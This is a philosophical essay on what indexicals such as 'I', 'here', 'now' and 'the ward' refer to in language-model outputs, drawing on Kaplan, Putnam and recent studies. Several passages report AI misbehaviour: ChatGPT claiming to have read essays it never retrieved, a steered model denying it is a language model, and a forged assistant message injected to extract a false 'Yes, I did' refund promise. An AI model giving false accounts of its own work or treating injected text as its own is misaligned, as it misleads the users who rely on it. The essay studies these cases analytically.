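Alder and Birch are hospitals in different cities. Each has one stroke ward, and each runs a copy of the same model with the same system prompt, which doesn't name the hospital. A nurse on each ward types "What is the ward's limit for lorazepam?" In both hospitals, the software retrieves a page headed "Single doses" that contains the sentence "The ward's limit is 4 mg." The pages are identical because both hospitals filled in the same template with the same figure. That figure is still correct at Alder, but the doctors at Birch reduced the limit to 2 mg last week and nobody has updated the page.

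The software always picks the most probable token, so both screens show the same answer, "The ward's limit is 4 mg," which is true at Alder and false at Birch. The two runs also produce the same internal vectors, so a researcher who examined every number in them could not tell which hospital was which.

In the aquarium example, one content could be true or false depending on what was in the tank. The hospital answers differ in content. The Alder answer means that Alder's ward has a limit of 4 mg, and the Birch answer means that Birch's ward does. Both nurses ask on the same morning in the same world, so two answers with the same content would be both true or both false, but one of these is true and the other is false. The weights, acquisition context and input text are the same in both cases, so the difference in content must come from the setting.

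The meaning of "the ward" does not single out one of the thousands of wards, so its reference must also depend on the setting. Roberts, in *Contextual influences on reference*, lists incomplete descriptions among the ways reference depends on context. Perry distinguishes words such as "yesterday", which refer automatically given the facts about the utterance, from phrases such as "that man", which also depend on whom the speaker means. "The ward" seems closer to "that man". The nurses mean different wards, and each answer can take its reference from the question, much as "she" takes its reference from "the pharmacist". Two identical computations can therefore pick out different wards, which would be hard to explain if the model had to pick one out by an intention of its own.

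One could object that the two answers do share a content whose truth depends on the ward as well as the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but the duplicate is in room 251. If their thoughts have the same narrow content, that content must be true or false relative to a person as well as a world, because both men are in the same world.

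The hospital answers could share a content of this kind, true relative to Alder's ward and false relative to Birch's. But that content would not be what we ordinarily mean by what someone says. Suppose the Birch nurse learns of the change and says "The ward's limit is 2 mg." She contradicts the answer on her own screen but not the one at Alder, so the two answers must have different contents in the ordinary sense. F_w returns contents in this ordinary sense.

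Suppose someone at Birch then corrects the page and the nurse asks again. The setting is much the same, but the model receives a different token where the page gives the limit, and the vectors can differ from that point on. If the model follows the page, its answer will now be true.

| | Alder | Birch, old page | Birch, corrected page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | same | same | same |
| Limit on the retrieved page | 4 mg | 4 mg | 2 mg |
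| Ward's actual limit | 4 mg | 2 mg | 2 mg |
| Answer | "The ward's limit is 4 mg." | "The ward's limit is 4 mg." | "The ward's limit is 2 mg." |
| Content | that Alder's limit is 4 mg | that Birch's limit is 4 mg | that Birch's limit is 2 mg |
| Truth value | true | false | true |

Correcting the page changes the content by changing which sentence the model generates. Text can also change the content while the sentence stays the same. If the heading were "Totals for 24 hours" instead of "Single doses", the model might still generate "The ward's limit is 4 mg", but the sentence would arguably be about a day's total. However, the nurse may not see the page and could reasonably take the answer to be about a single dose, and it isn't obvious whether her reading or the page should determine the content.

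A different setting, with the same text, can change only what the sentence is about, as it does between Alder and Birch.

### Where to draw the line around the model

Narrow content depends only on what is inside a system, so it matters where the system's boundary is. For people, philosophers usually draw it around the body or the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even then, asking for the narrow content of Oscar's belief that water is wet may not pick out a definite state. It may be like asking for the weight of "that thing over there", which could be a dog, its fur or its front leg. For a deployed model, there are at least three places to draw the boundary.

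If we draw the boundary around the weights, two copies of a model are duplicates even if one is answering a question about lorazepam and the other is writing a sonnet. They share the whole function, F_w, but not the content of any particular sentence.

We could also include the input text. Duplicates would then need the same text as well as the same weights, and what they share is F_w with p already filled in:

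G(a, d) = F_w(a)(p, d)

The function G takes only the acquisition context and the setting as inputs. In the hospital example, G returns a content about Alder's ward for Alder's setting and one about Birch's ward for Birch's.

Finally, we could draw the line around the whole running state, which includes the weights, the text and all the vectors the model has computed so far. The weights and the text determine the vectors, apart from small rounding differences between chips. If the software picks tokens at random, its choices become part of the text. So runs with the same weights and text will almost always have the same running state, and the last sentence will have the same narrow content, G. But the vectors are now among the internal states that could have contents. The narrow content of the vector at "ward" in a particular layer, for example, would be a function from the acquisition context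 and the setting to whatever the vector represents.

| What counts as internal | What duplicates share | Narrow content | Status of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | weights | F_w | part of the context |
| Weights and input text | weights and input text | G, for the last sentence | internal |
| Whole running state | weights, input text and vectors | G, and a similar function for each vector that represents something | internal |

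The Alder and Birch runs are duplicates in all three rows, so their difference in content is never narrow. It would be narrow only if we counted the hospital as part of the model.

Putnam's Oscars are most like duplicates of the whole running state, because they match in what they are currently thinking as well as in what they have learned. Counting only the weights as internal is narrower, like counting Oscar's long-term knowledge as internal but treating the page in front of him and his current train of thought as his surroundings. This would be an odd way to divide up a person, whose memory changes as he reads. But a model's weights stay the same while it reads, and thousands of conversations can use the same weights at once, which makes the weights a natural counterpart to Kaplan's character. Still, weights do nothing without input text, so someone who wants to know what a model is representing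 at a given moment has reason to include the text.

Whether we count the input text as internal to the model affects how we can study what the weights contribute to meaning. Suppose we give one copy of a model film reviews in which "blue" marks praise, and another copy reviews in which it marks hostility. If only the weights are internal, the copies are duplicates that use "blue" differently because of their context, and we can ask how much of the word's meaning comes from the weights and how much from the prompt. If the input text is internal too, the copies are not duplicates, so the difference between them is not evidence about whether the content of "blue" is narrow. We could still compare the effects of the weights and the prompt, but only as two parts of the same inner state, as we might ask how much a person's thought depends on memory and how much on what they have just read.

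## What "I", "here" and "now" refer to in a model's output

Under Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to the agent of the context. The agent is easy to identify when a person speaks aloud, but there are several candidates when a chatbot's screen shows "I made a mistake in the second line". Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists the trained model, the computing process that produced the text, the part of that process that serves one user, and the model together with the saved state of one conversation. "I" could also refer to the character that a system prompt describes, to the company behind the chatbot, or to nothing.

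### Candidates for "I"

The company is the easiest candidate for what "I" refers to to rule out. If "I" referred to Anthropic in "I was made by Anthropic", the sentence would mean that Anthropic made itself. The company may still matter in another way, since *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output can have meaning because of its designers' intentions, and anotherpanacea, in *What "I" Means, Technically*, calls the pronoun a product choice. But someone can choose a word without being what it refers to. When a manufacturer prints "Wind me up" on the base of a toy, "me" refers to the toy, not the manufacturer.

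In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his three reasons for rejecting the model itself as what we talk to: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single character fits it. The second reason raises the most difficulty for taking "I" to refer to the model, because "I misread your question, but now I see what you meant" describes a change, and the weights stay the same.

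Hardware is also a poor candidate for what "I" refers to. Machines in New York, Texas and California may process successive steps of one conversation, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. If "I" referred to a machine, "As I said above" would often be false, because a different machine would have produced the earlier text.

The remaining candidate is the conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Some products switch models partway through, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length, so one conversation can contain two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with Amazon's shopping cart, which customers see as one cart although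 machines around the world maintain it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner in such a conversation is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, eight attention heads (parallel versions of the attention step) in each of 80 layers can draw on 100 earlier positions, which makes 64,000 links of 128 numbers each. A different model would have to compute its own vectors from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin still prefer the virtual instance to the thread when the model changes.

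Their argument is about where a mind would begin and end, and the requirements for "I" to refer to something may be weaker. Suppose one model recommends the 9.15 train, the software switches models, and the next reply includes "As I said, take the 9.15". Most users would accept this as true, which it is if "I" refers to the thread but not if it refers to the new virtual instance.

Shanahan doubts that we have to choose a single referent for "I", and thinks the word can shift between uses. If a user complains about a remark in another window, a model could reasonably deny having made it, and in that reply "I" covers only one conversation. But in "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", Shanahan takes "I" to reach beyond the conversation, which could at most help to train the model later. That training would change the weights, so "I" can't refer to the present weights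 either. The sentence may be about a product that lasts through many versions, or it may be false. Other sentences that seem to be about the weights don't need a second referent. Someone who says "I'm in the phone book" is referring to himself, although only his name is in the book. "I have seventy billion parameters" could likewise be about a thread, which has those parameters through the model it runs on.

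System prompts make it harder to say what "I" refers to, because they give the assistant a character. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles, and Shanahan still compares a model to an improvising actor who keeps many possible characters open at once. Beckmann and Butlin think this picture underrates the characters, since companies now train models towards a fairly stable assistant. They add two candidates for what "I" refers to: the persona within one conversation and the persona across all of a model's conversations.

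Some replies from Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) are hard to reconcile with the idea that "I" refers to whatever persona is active. When researchers gave the model a role-play prompt and then asked whether it was a large language model, it said it was, but that it was "also an engineer". When they pushed the model's internal vectors away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. If "I" referred to a human character, that denial would be true, and a user who believed it would have no reason to complain.

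*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires, so on its view "I" refers to nothing. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy argue that neither a model nor the characters it plays occupies the sort of space in which "I" and "here" could pick out suitable referents. This requirement is too strong for "I". Kaplan's contexts include a place, but his rule for "I" uses only the agent, and a kidnapped woman with no idea where she is can still refer to herself as "I". Baggio and Murphy also argue that models cannot form intentions to refer, which is a harder objection to answer.

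Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that social conventions give a chatbot's sentences their ordinary meaning, whether or not there is a mind behind them. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, its reply began "I'll know by reading them". It then praised essays that it had not retrieved. The obvious complaint is that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have read them. Anyone who thinks "I" refers to nothing has to explain how a sentence about nobody misled her. She may only have been playing along, as readers do with a character in a novel, but playing along with fiction doesn't usually have practical consequences like losing an afternoon's work.

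Conventions may determine that "I" refers to the speaker without determining what the speaker is. In ordinary chat, the conversation thread is the best candidate for the speaker. But if a user asks for a letter of complaint, then signs and posts it, "I" in the letter refers to the user, even though a model generated every word.

### A false date

A system prompt gives the date as 1 June 2026, but nobody has updated it and the run takes place on 9 June. A user types "My visa ends on 1 June. How long have I got?", and the model outputs "Today is 1 June, so your visa ends today."

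| | If the setting decides | If the prompt decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Today" refers to | 9 June | 1 June |
| "Today is 1 June" | false | true |
| "Your visa ends today" | false | true |

The better view is that "today" refers to 9 June, not to the date in the prompt, just as "yesterday" referred to a day in 1786 when Rip Van Winkle used it. If "today" referred to whatever date the prompt contained, the model could never get the date wrong by repeating the prompt. The user would also have received a true answer and misunderstood it, but she understood the English and is eight days late because the answer was wrong.

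Sometimes the date in the prompt does seem to determine what "today" refers to. A teacher might type "Today is 14 July 1789" so that pupils can question a Parisian, and "today" in the replies would then refer to that date. People do the same in ordinary speech, as when a history teacher says "And now Caesar crosses the Rubicon". *On detonating the metasemantics of indexicals in answering machine cases* attributes such uses to pragmatics, meaning what speakers do with words, rather than to the rules governing the words themselves. The visa prompt and the teacher's prompt have the same form but differ in their purpose and in what readers know about it. These facts belong to the setting, so the setting determines whether a date in the text counts.

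### Answering machines and stored answers

In the examples so far, the model has produced each answer at about the time the user reads it. A recorded message, however, is heard after it is made. Millions of people have recorded "I'm not here now" on answering machines, and callers have learned something true from it. *The Answering Machine Paradox* (Sidelle 1991) explains why this is puzzling. Under the usual rules, "I", "here" and "now" refer to the speaker, the place of the utterance and its time, so it seems that "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it and "I am not here now" is always false.

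Bianchi (2008), in *Indexical speech acts and pornography*, describes the philosopher Jennifer Saul's view that only two contexts could be relevant to a recorded message, the one where someone records it and the one where someone hears it. Most solutions treat the time of hearing as the relevant one, but disagree about why.

Sidelle answers that the owner of the answering machine arranges to make an utterance later. If I plant a bomb on a plane, I destroy the plane when the bomb goes off, even if I am thousands of miles away. In the same way, I can make an utterance at home while I am at the cinema. Sidelle therefore keeps the rules for "here" and "now" and gives up the assumption that speakers are always where their utterances are. *Indexicals and utterance production* (2010) also separates the agent, the production of the sentence, and the means the agent chooses to communicate it, which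 usually go together.

In 1998 Stefano Predelli proposed instead that the words refer to parts of the context in which the speaker intends people to interpret them. This explains ordinary messages, but it needs limits. If intention alone settled what "now" refers to, a speaker could use it for any time at all. Another problem arises when someone reads a message at a time the speaker didn't intend. Suppose Ben leaves "I'm not here now" on his office door on Friday evening for a colleague who is due on Saturday, but the colleague turns up on Monday, when Ben is at his desk. The note is still true if Ben's intention sets the context, but it looks false to the colleague. Some philosophers prefer to use the context that a reader would recognise as relevant.

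On Eliot Michaelson's account in *Shifty Characters*, the use of certain recording technology gives "I", "here" and "now" new characters, or rules for what they refer to. These nearly always agree with the old ones when nobody is recording. In *Indexicality and The Answering Machine Paradox*, Michaelson and Cohen (2013) also consider pragmatic solutions, on which the words keep the meanings Kaplan described and callers infer what the message is meant to convey. *I’m Here Now, But I Won’t Be Here When You Get This* analyzes the message in terms of what would make it fictionally true.

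Stored answers raise the same problem for models. An airline's model generates "Flight 212 is on time as of now" at eight in the morning, and the software shows that sentence to everyone who asks until noon. At ten the flight is delayed, and at eleven a passenger reads the sentence. It is true if "now" refers to the time it was generated, and false if "now" refers to the time it is read.

Predelli's solution requires someone's intention, so if models have none, it must rely on the airline's. That works as long as somebody at the airline has thought about stored answers. Sidelle could likewise treat the airline as having arranged later utterances, which would mean that the airline, rather than the thread, makes them. A rule for the medium, such as Michaelson's, suits machine-written text better because it doesn't require an intention on each occasion. But it does require an established practice,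 and people have been reading chatbot output for only a few years. Passengers may not know that airlines store answers.

### Where "here" is

Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is located, if "here" is to refer to that place. The data centre running the model is a poor candidate, because a user in Lisbon who reads "There are two pharmacies near here" wants to know about pharmacies in Lisbon, not ones near a data centre in Texas.

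The answering machine suggests a better one. When Sidelle moved house, he found he didn't need to change his message, because "here" referred to wherever the machine played it, even though he had recorded it somewhere else. So "here" doesn't always refer to the speaker's own location, and it may still refer to a place when the speaker has no location. In the Lisbon reply, "here" refers to the user's surroundings. If the system prompt wrongly places the user in Porto and there are no pharmacies near the user in Lisbon, the reply is false.

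Sidelle also notes that "here" can refer to a place the speaker indicates, which can be anything from a spot on the floor to the whole universe. "Here" can also refer to the conversation itself, as in "We've covered a lot here". Baggio and Murphy's doubt has more force when there is no user. If a model runs overnight and writes "All quiet here" in a log that nobody will read, "here" might refer to the data centre, the files the model is working on, or no place.

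### Captain Smith

Kaplan held that no expression in English can change the context for the words inside it, and he called expressions that would do so "monsters". If John says "Andrew said that I went to Buckhead", "I" refers to John, not Andrew. Kaplan did not count quotation as an exception, because in "Andrew said, 'I went to Buckhead'", John displays Andrew's words instead of using them. *Deictic center split in delayed interpretation paradoxes* points out that a true "I am not here now" would be a shift of the kind that Kaplan prohibits.

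Some languages seem to have monsters, operators that shift the context in which words like "I" are interpreted. *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) gives a Turkish sentence that translates word for word as "Burak again I graduated thinks". It can mean that Burak thinks the speaker graduated or that Burak thinks he himself did, and linguists have found evidence that the second reading is not quotation. Both readings are possible if the inner clause has an ordinary tensed verb, but if a suffix turns the verb into a noun, "I" can only refer to the speaker. Linguists have also described such shifts in Amharic, Zazaki, Uyghur, Nez Perce and Japanese.

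A system prompt that begins "You are Captain Smith" does not grammatically shift what "I" refers to in the replies, even though they seem to be about Smith. A monster affects the words inside its own sentence, and the replies are separate sentences. There are also problems with saying that the prompt replaces the agent of the whole conversation, so that "I have sailed round Cape Horn" becomes a claim about Smith. If the company made Smith up, the claim is about nobody. This view also gives the wrong result when the user stops playing and asks "Seriously, is there a person there?" If Smith were the agent, "Yes, I'm a person" would be true, or at least true of the Smith in the story. But the user is asking about the thing producing the replies, which isn't a person, so the answer is false.

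The Captain Smith prompt sets up a pretence. Within the story, "I" refers to Smith, but outside the story it still refers to whatever it did before. Prompts of the same form don't always begin a pretence, however. "You are Ada, the library's assistant" gives a name to something that really is the library's assistant, so "I'm Ada" is true.

### Tests with other people's indexicals

To test whether models can work out what indexicals refer to in other people's sentences, Oğuz and colleagues wrote 156 multiple-choice questions about Turkish sentences that leave out the word for "I", as Turkish speakers often do. Each sentence followed a short story that favoured reading the "I" as either the speaker or the person whose thought the sentence reported. Half the questions used a kind of inner clause that allows "I" to shift from the speaker to that person, and the rest used a kind that blocks the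 shift. The prompts included five worked examples.

| Model | Clause allows a shift | Clause blocks a shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 53% |
| Cohere-AYA | 75% | 76% |
| Trendyol-LLM | 50% | 50% |
| Turkcell-LLM | 57% | 9% |
| Always choosing the speaker | 50% | 100% |

The last row is a useful comparison because the speaker was the right answer to three-quarters of the questions. GPT-4 averaged 72 per cent, slightly less than a program would score by ignoring the sentences and always choosing the speaker. The story was the only factor that clearly affected the choices of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Cohere-AYA. Their answers followed the story even where the grammar allowed only one answer.

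In English, words like "I" and "here" shift to the reported speaker's perspective only inside quotation, so a test can compare quoted with unquoted sentences. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz, 2025) makes this comparison with 1,600 questions, 400 each for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". GPT-4o generated the questions, and the researchers checked a quarter of them. In a typical question, the speaker describes Peter as arrogant or kind, then says either "Peter says that I am smart" or "Peter says, 'I am smart'". The description should not affect the answer, because "I" refers to the speaker in the first sentence and to Peter in the second.

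GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 99 per cent on unquoted "I". When "I" was inside quotation marks, three of them still scored 89 per cent or more, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17 per cent when the story favoured the wrong answer. All four did worse on "you", and the story again biased them towards wrong answers. For unquoted "here", they relied almost completely on the story, scoring above 96 per cent with one kind of story and below 2 per cent with the other. Claude and Gemini always interpreted "tomorrow" as the day after the speaker's utterance, even inside quotation marks, where it means the day after the quoted person spoke.

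The results for "here" may be less bad than they look. If "here" can refer to a place that a speaker has merely indicated, as Sidelle says, a story set in Atlanta might make Atlanta a fair reading even without quotation marks. This argument doesn't apply to "tomorrow". All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

### Text a model treats as its own

Interpreting someone else's "I" is different from using "I" to refer to oneself. A model could answer all 1,600 questions correctly even if the "I" in its own replies referred to nothing, and a man who misreads every pronoun in a novel still refers to himself when he says "I".

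*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a model's own "I". Chat software labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. The researchers put the same text under each label in turn and compared the model's internal vectors. In 13 of 25 models, the vectors for the assistant's version stood apart from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 models could also recognise the assistant's messages, and none of the other 12 could. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the label was the assistant's and at most 0.07 otherwise.

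Li and colleagues then edited the vectors of assistant messages, replacing their values along just eight directions per layer with those the same text had as a user message. This removed the recognition in all six models they edited. They also tested the edits in a guessing game in which nobody asks who wrote what. In one message, the writer says they have chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message is its own and guess if it is the user's. In the models that could play properly, editing the vectors could change which role they took.

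These models track a message's label, regardless of who wrote the text. A customer could therefore write "I'll refund you in full", have software insert it as an assistant message, and ask "Did you promise me a refund?" A model that relied on the label might well answer "Yes, I did." If "I" refers to the thread, that answer is false, because no model in the conversation produced the promise. The model would be wrong about who was speaking because of the label, just as it was wrong about the date in the visa case because of the system prompt.

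## Whether such a function is a kind of meaning

The character of "I" is clearly a kind of meaning. People learn it when they learn English, and it explains why "I am in Paris now" is about Amira when she says it and about Ben when he does. F_w also takes a context and returns a content, but so do many other things, and some philosophers have argued that the functions White and Fodor described are not meanings. These philosophers' arguments are about human thought, and applying them to networks is an extension they did not make.

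### "Water" and "I"

Burge rejected Putnam's suggestion that "water" has an indexical component. He pointed out in "Other Bodies" (1982) that an indexical can change its reference from one occasion to the next while the language stays the same, and that "water" doesn't. Oscar is wrong if he lands on Twin Earth and calls a lake of XYZ "water". He would be right if the word meant "the liquid people call 'water' around here", since "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. People there use a different word that looks and sounds the same, much as the German "Gift" looks like an English word but means poison.

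Burge seems right about the English word, but White's function and F_w give the same result for Oscar, because both separate the context of acquisition from the context of use. So F_w doesn't treat "water" as an indexical, though it does allow that a network with the same weights could have come from writers who called something else "water".

The comparison with character is weaker at this first step. Anyone who understands "I" knows that other people use it to refer to themselves, but someone can understand "water" without knowing what the word would have meant if she had grown up on another planet. The step from the acquisition context to F_w(a) describes how content depends on history, and neither a speaker nor a network has to know about this dependence or apply it as a rule.

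The step also matters more for some words than for others. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls a word Twin-Earthable if twins could use it for different things even when neither defers to other speakers. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not. But a language model gets its words from people's writing. If it defers to those writers about every word, as Burge's patient defers about "arthritis", the acquisition context could matter even for "zero", since there could be writers who used that word for another number.

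### Truth conditions and ineffability

Fodor himself noticed two difficulties with treating narrow content as a function. The first is that the function Oscar and Twin Oscar share has no truth conditions until we supply a context. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, wide content gives a thought its truth conditions, so the function may not deserve to be called content.

Kaplan's character also lacks truth conditions. "I was insulted yesterday" is true or false only relative to a speaker and a day, but the sentence is still meaningful. So the objection shows only that F_w is not itself a content, and F_w can still be a kind of meaning. If truth conditions that duplicates share are needed, the diagonal proposition provides them.

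Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, understand a state's content as what the state represents, and they think a theory of narrow content should assign to each thought only contents that it really represents. "The tank contains water" represents a tank and a liquid, not a function from contexts to contents. By this standard, F_w is not narrow content, and "narrow character" would be a better name for it.

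The second difficulty is that we seem unable to say what the shared meaning is. To express it, we would need a sentence with exactly that meaning, but English sentences about water have wide contents. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich proposed adding brackets to English, so that "[water is wet]" would cover the brain states of everyone who believes that water is wet, together with the matching states of their duplicates. Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, so this puts them in the same group, although they think of water in very different ways. A notion of narrow content that groups them together is of little use for explaining how each reasons.

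We can still describe a function without having a synonym for it. "The speaker" doesn't mean the same as "I", but we can use it to state the rule for "I". In the aquarium example, the table described part of F_w by listing the contents it returned in four situations. We can't expect to state the whole function in one line, as we can the rule for "I", because a rule that depends on billions of weights may have no summary much shorter than the weights themselves.

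### Any internal state has a function

A kettle in Bristol is a little over a hundred miles from London, and the same kettle in Leeds would be about 170 miles away. The kettle therefore has a function from places to distances from London, and this function stays the same wherever the kettle is. But every teapot has the same function, and nothing inside the kettle explains the distances.

In "On What's in the Head" (1989), Stalnaker raised a worry of this kind about narrow content. A function from contexts to contents is easy to define for any internal state, so having one doesn't show that the state has a meaning. Fodor said what the function was supposed to do but didn't explain how the state of a person's head determines it. Stalnaker also thought that Twin Earth stories make separating the head's contribution from the world's look too easy. In the story, Oscar and his twin share all their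 internal properties, but we can't work out from this which of those properties matter.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, a summary of their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, give an even more trivial example. Suppose we assign the same content to every possible thought. Duplicates will then share their contents, so the assignment is narrow, but we learn nothing from it about anyone's mind. They conclude that "content is in the head" is an interesting claim only if we add a condition the contents must meet, such as giving each thought the right truth value or explaining why some thoughts follow from others.

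F_w isn't as trivial as that, because it has to return the content that a sentence actually has in each context. But it could still resemble the kettle's function. A kettle's distance from London doesn't depend on the kettle's internal structure, and F_w might likewise not depend on the weights. This would be true for English sentences if a network's words inherit their reference through a chain of use, as Luke's "Peano" does. The weights would then not explain why "The tank contains water" is about water.

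The objection is less effective against a function for internal vectors, which have no public meaning to inherit. What a vector represents, if anything, depends partly on how the rest of the network produces and uses it. So a defender of F_w can answer Stalnaker by counting the function as a meaning provided by the weights only if different weights would have given a different function. Many vectors could meet this condition, but ordinary English sentences may not.

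The lecture notes *views of narrow content* contain two further complaints about the property that all duplicates of people with a given belief share. One is that we have no idea what the property is. This is much less of a problem for a network, since we can list every weight and change some of them to see what happens. Such experiments can also help with Stalnaker's question about which internal properties matter.

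The other complaint is that we can identify the shared property only by starting from a belief with wide content. If wide content can't explain behaviour, it is hard to see how a property defined from it could. The complaint applies to F_w too, since we fill in its values by working out what a sentence means in each context. The weights and the input text are enough to explain why a network output "water" instead of "sand", and F_w adds nothing.

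Whether such a function is a kind of meaning may depend on how a system gets from a context to a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the difference between a mathematical function and the procedure a computer uses to calculate it. A language model has no procedure that takes Earth or Twin Earth as an input and returns a liquid, but it may have something like a procedure for the second step, from the input text to a referent. If the text mentions Ward 7 and the user then asks about "the ward", a capable model can use the mention to find the right limit.

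### What to hold constant

To find out what content a state would have in another context, we have to imagine the same state there. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) asked what makes it the same state. They were arguing about whether explaining something in physical terms requires an analysis of our concepts, and *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001) took the opposite side. Their problem affects any attempt to find a narrow content by imagining the same mental state in different worlds.

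Suppose Oscar's belief that water is wet involves something like a sentence in his brain. If we hold only that symbol constant, we have to include creatures in whose brains it means that dogs have fur. This is much too loose, because the diagonal proposition then comes out true in a world with no watery liquid, as long as dogs there have fur. If we instead require the symbol to mean that water is wet, we exclude Twin Oscar, whose symbol is about XYZ but who was supposed to share Oscar's narrow content. Requiring the symbol to keep its narrow content would give us the right worlds, but we would already need to know the narrow content we are trying to find.

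Holding all of a network's weights constant seems to avoid this dilemma. The weights are numbers, so we can specify them without mentioning any content, wide or narrow. They also provide much more information about a symbol than its shape does, because they determine how the network responds to it alongside every other symbol. Whether this is enough depends on what connects the network's numbers with words.

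### A permuted token table

Suppose an engineer leaves the weights alone but rearranges the table that links token numbers to strings of characters, by swapping pairs of entries, including these:

| Token number | Original table | Permuted table |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The | Most |
| 52 | tank | dogs |
| 87 | contains | have |
| 93 | water | fur |
| 4 | . | . |

If the network outputs 11, 52, 87, 93, 4, a screen using the original table shows "The tank contains water." A screen using the permuted table shows "Most dogs have fur." The network computes the same vectors and probabilities from the same input numbers whichever table is in use.

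An aquarium visitor who didn't know about the change would think the second sentence was about dogs. But inside the network, 93 still has the connections it acquired in training to the numbers that then stood for "river", "thirst" and "tap". Staff who learned the permuted table as a code could type their questions in it and decode the answers, so to them "Most dogs have fur" would mean that the tank contains water. The network would work as well for them as it did before.

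The weights alone therefore determine only the function that the computer calculates, from numbers to probabilities, and not a function from contexts to contents. To get a content, we also need at least the table and the language in which people use the strings. If the aquarium adopts the code, that language changes, but the weights and the table stay the same.

It is also possible to change the weights while leaving the text a user sees exactly the same. Let t(s) be the token number of a string s, and let E be the embedding table, so that E_i is the vector for token i. A permutation π gives each token a new number, so the new tokenizer is

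t′(s) = π(t(s)).

Now move each row of the embedding table to its token's new number:

E′_π(i) = E_i.

The vector for a string s in the new system is then

E′_t′(s) = E′_π(t(s)) = E_t(s),

which is the vector it had before. If the engineer reorders the output weights in the same way, every string also gets the same probability as before. The list of weights is different, but no user could tell.

So the weights determine the function only together with the table. We can count the table as part of the model, in which case the function belongs to the pair (w, t). The definition of F_w is equivalent, because it already takes the tokenizer as given.

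Even with the table fixed, a string such as "water" could mean something else in another language, so part of Block and Stalnaker's problem remains. But the training text limits how far the string's meaning can vary. For 93 to be about fur in a network with the original table, people who used "water" to mean fur would have to have written billions of sentences that matched ours character for character. They would have to say about fur exactly what we say about water. This would be a far bigger coincidence than matching books on two planets whose liquids differ only in their chemistry.

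A coincidence that large is still possible in the philosophers' sense. F_w would return a content about fur for those writers. This isn't a problem for F_w, because its value for one acquisition context doesn't affect its values for others. But the diagonal proposition would count as true in a world where the tank held fur and these writers had produced the training text, so Block and Stalnaker's argument damages the diagonal proposition more than it damages F_w.

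Holding every weight constant creates another problem for F_w, since even a little more training on football results would give a model a new function for "water". This is an extreme form of an objection to Block's own 1986 theory of narrow content, which identified narrow content with a state's role in reasoning. Critics objected that almost any change of belief would then change the meanings of nearly all of a person's thoughts. We could try to hold constant only the weights that matter to the meaning of "water", but to decide which weights those are, we would need some idea of the meaning we were trying to find, which brings back the circularity.

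### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's main argument starts from the requirement that a thought's narrow content should give it the right truth value. Duplicates share their narrow contents, so if one duplicate's thought is true and the other's is false, something besides content must account for the difference. The state of the world isn't enough, because Varnsen and his twin each think "I am in room 250" in the same world but sit in different rooms. We could make truth relative to the thinker as well as to the world.

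The next case is Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats exactly as she travels between Earth and Twin Earth. A thought about "water" can be true on one planet and false when it recurs on the other. The thinker is the same both times, so truth would have to be relative to a time as well as to a thinker.

Mirror Man's left half mirrors his right half. On his left is a person called Kit, and on his right is a perfect wax copy of Kit. He has two matching thoughts, one in each half of his brain, that we would express as "Kit is human". The thought about Kit is true, and the one about the wax copy is false. Both thoughts belong to the same thinker at the same time in the same world. Since they match in every internal respect, they must also have the same narrow content.

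We could make truth relative to the individual thought. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne agree that this handles the case, but it makes narrow content trivial again, because we could then give every thought the same content, roughly "this thought is true", and explain all differences in truth value by the differences between the thoughts themselves. In *Reply to Pietroski* (2021), they also argue against avoiding the problem by giving up the idea that contents determine what words apply to.

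### Two requests at once

Servers often process several requests together with one copy of the weights. Suppose the hospitals Alder and Birch share a server, and the two nurses send their questions at the same time, before anyone has corrected the Birch page. The server outputs "The ward's limit is 4 mg" twice, and the answer is again true at Alder and false at Birch.

What this case shows depends on what we count as the agent.

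| If the agent is | Number of agents | Similar case | Can world, agent and time account for the truth values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | one | Mirror Man | no |
| the conversation | two | Varnsen and his duplicate | yes |

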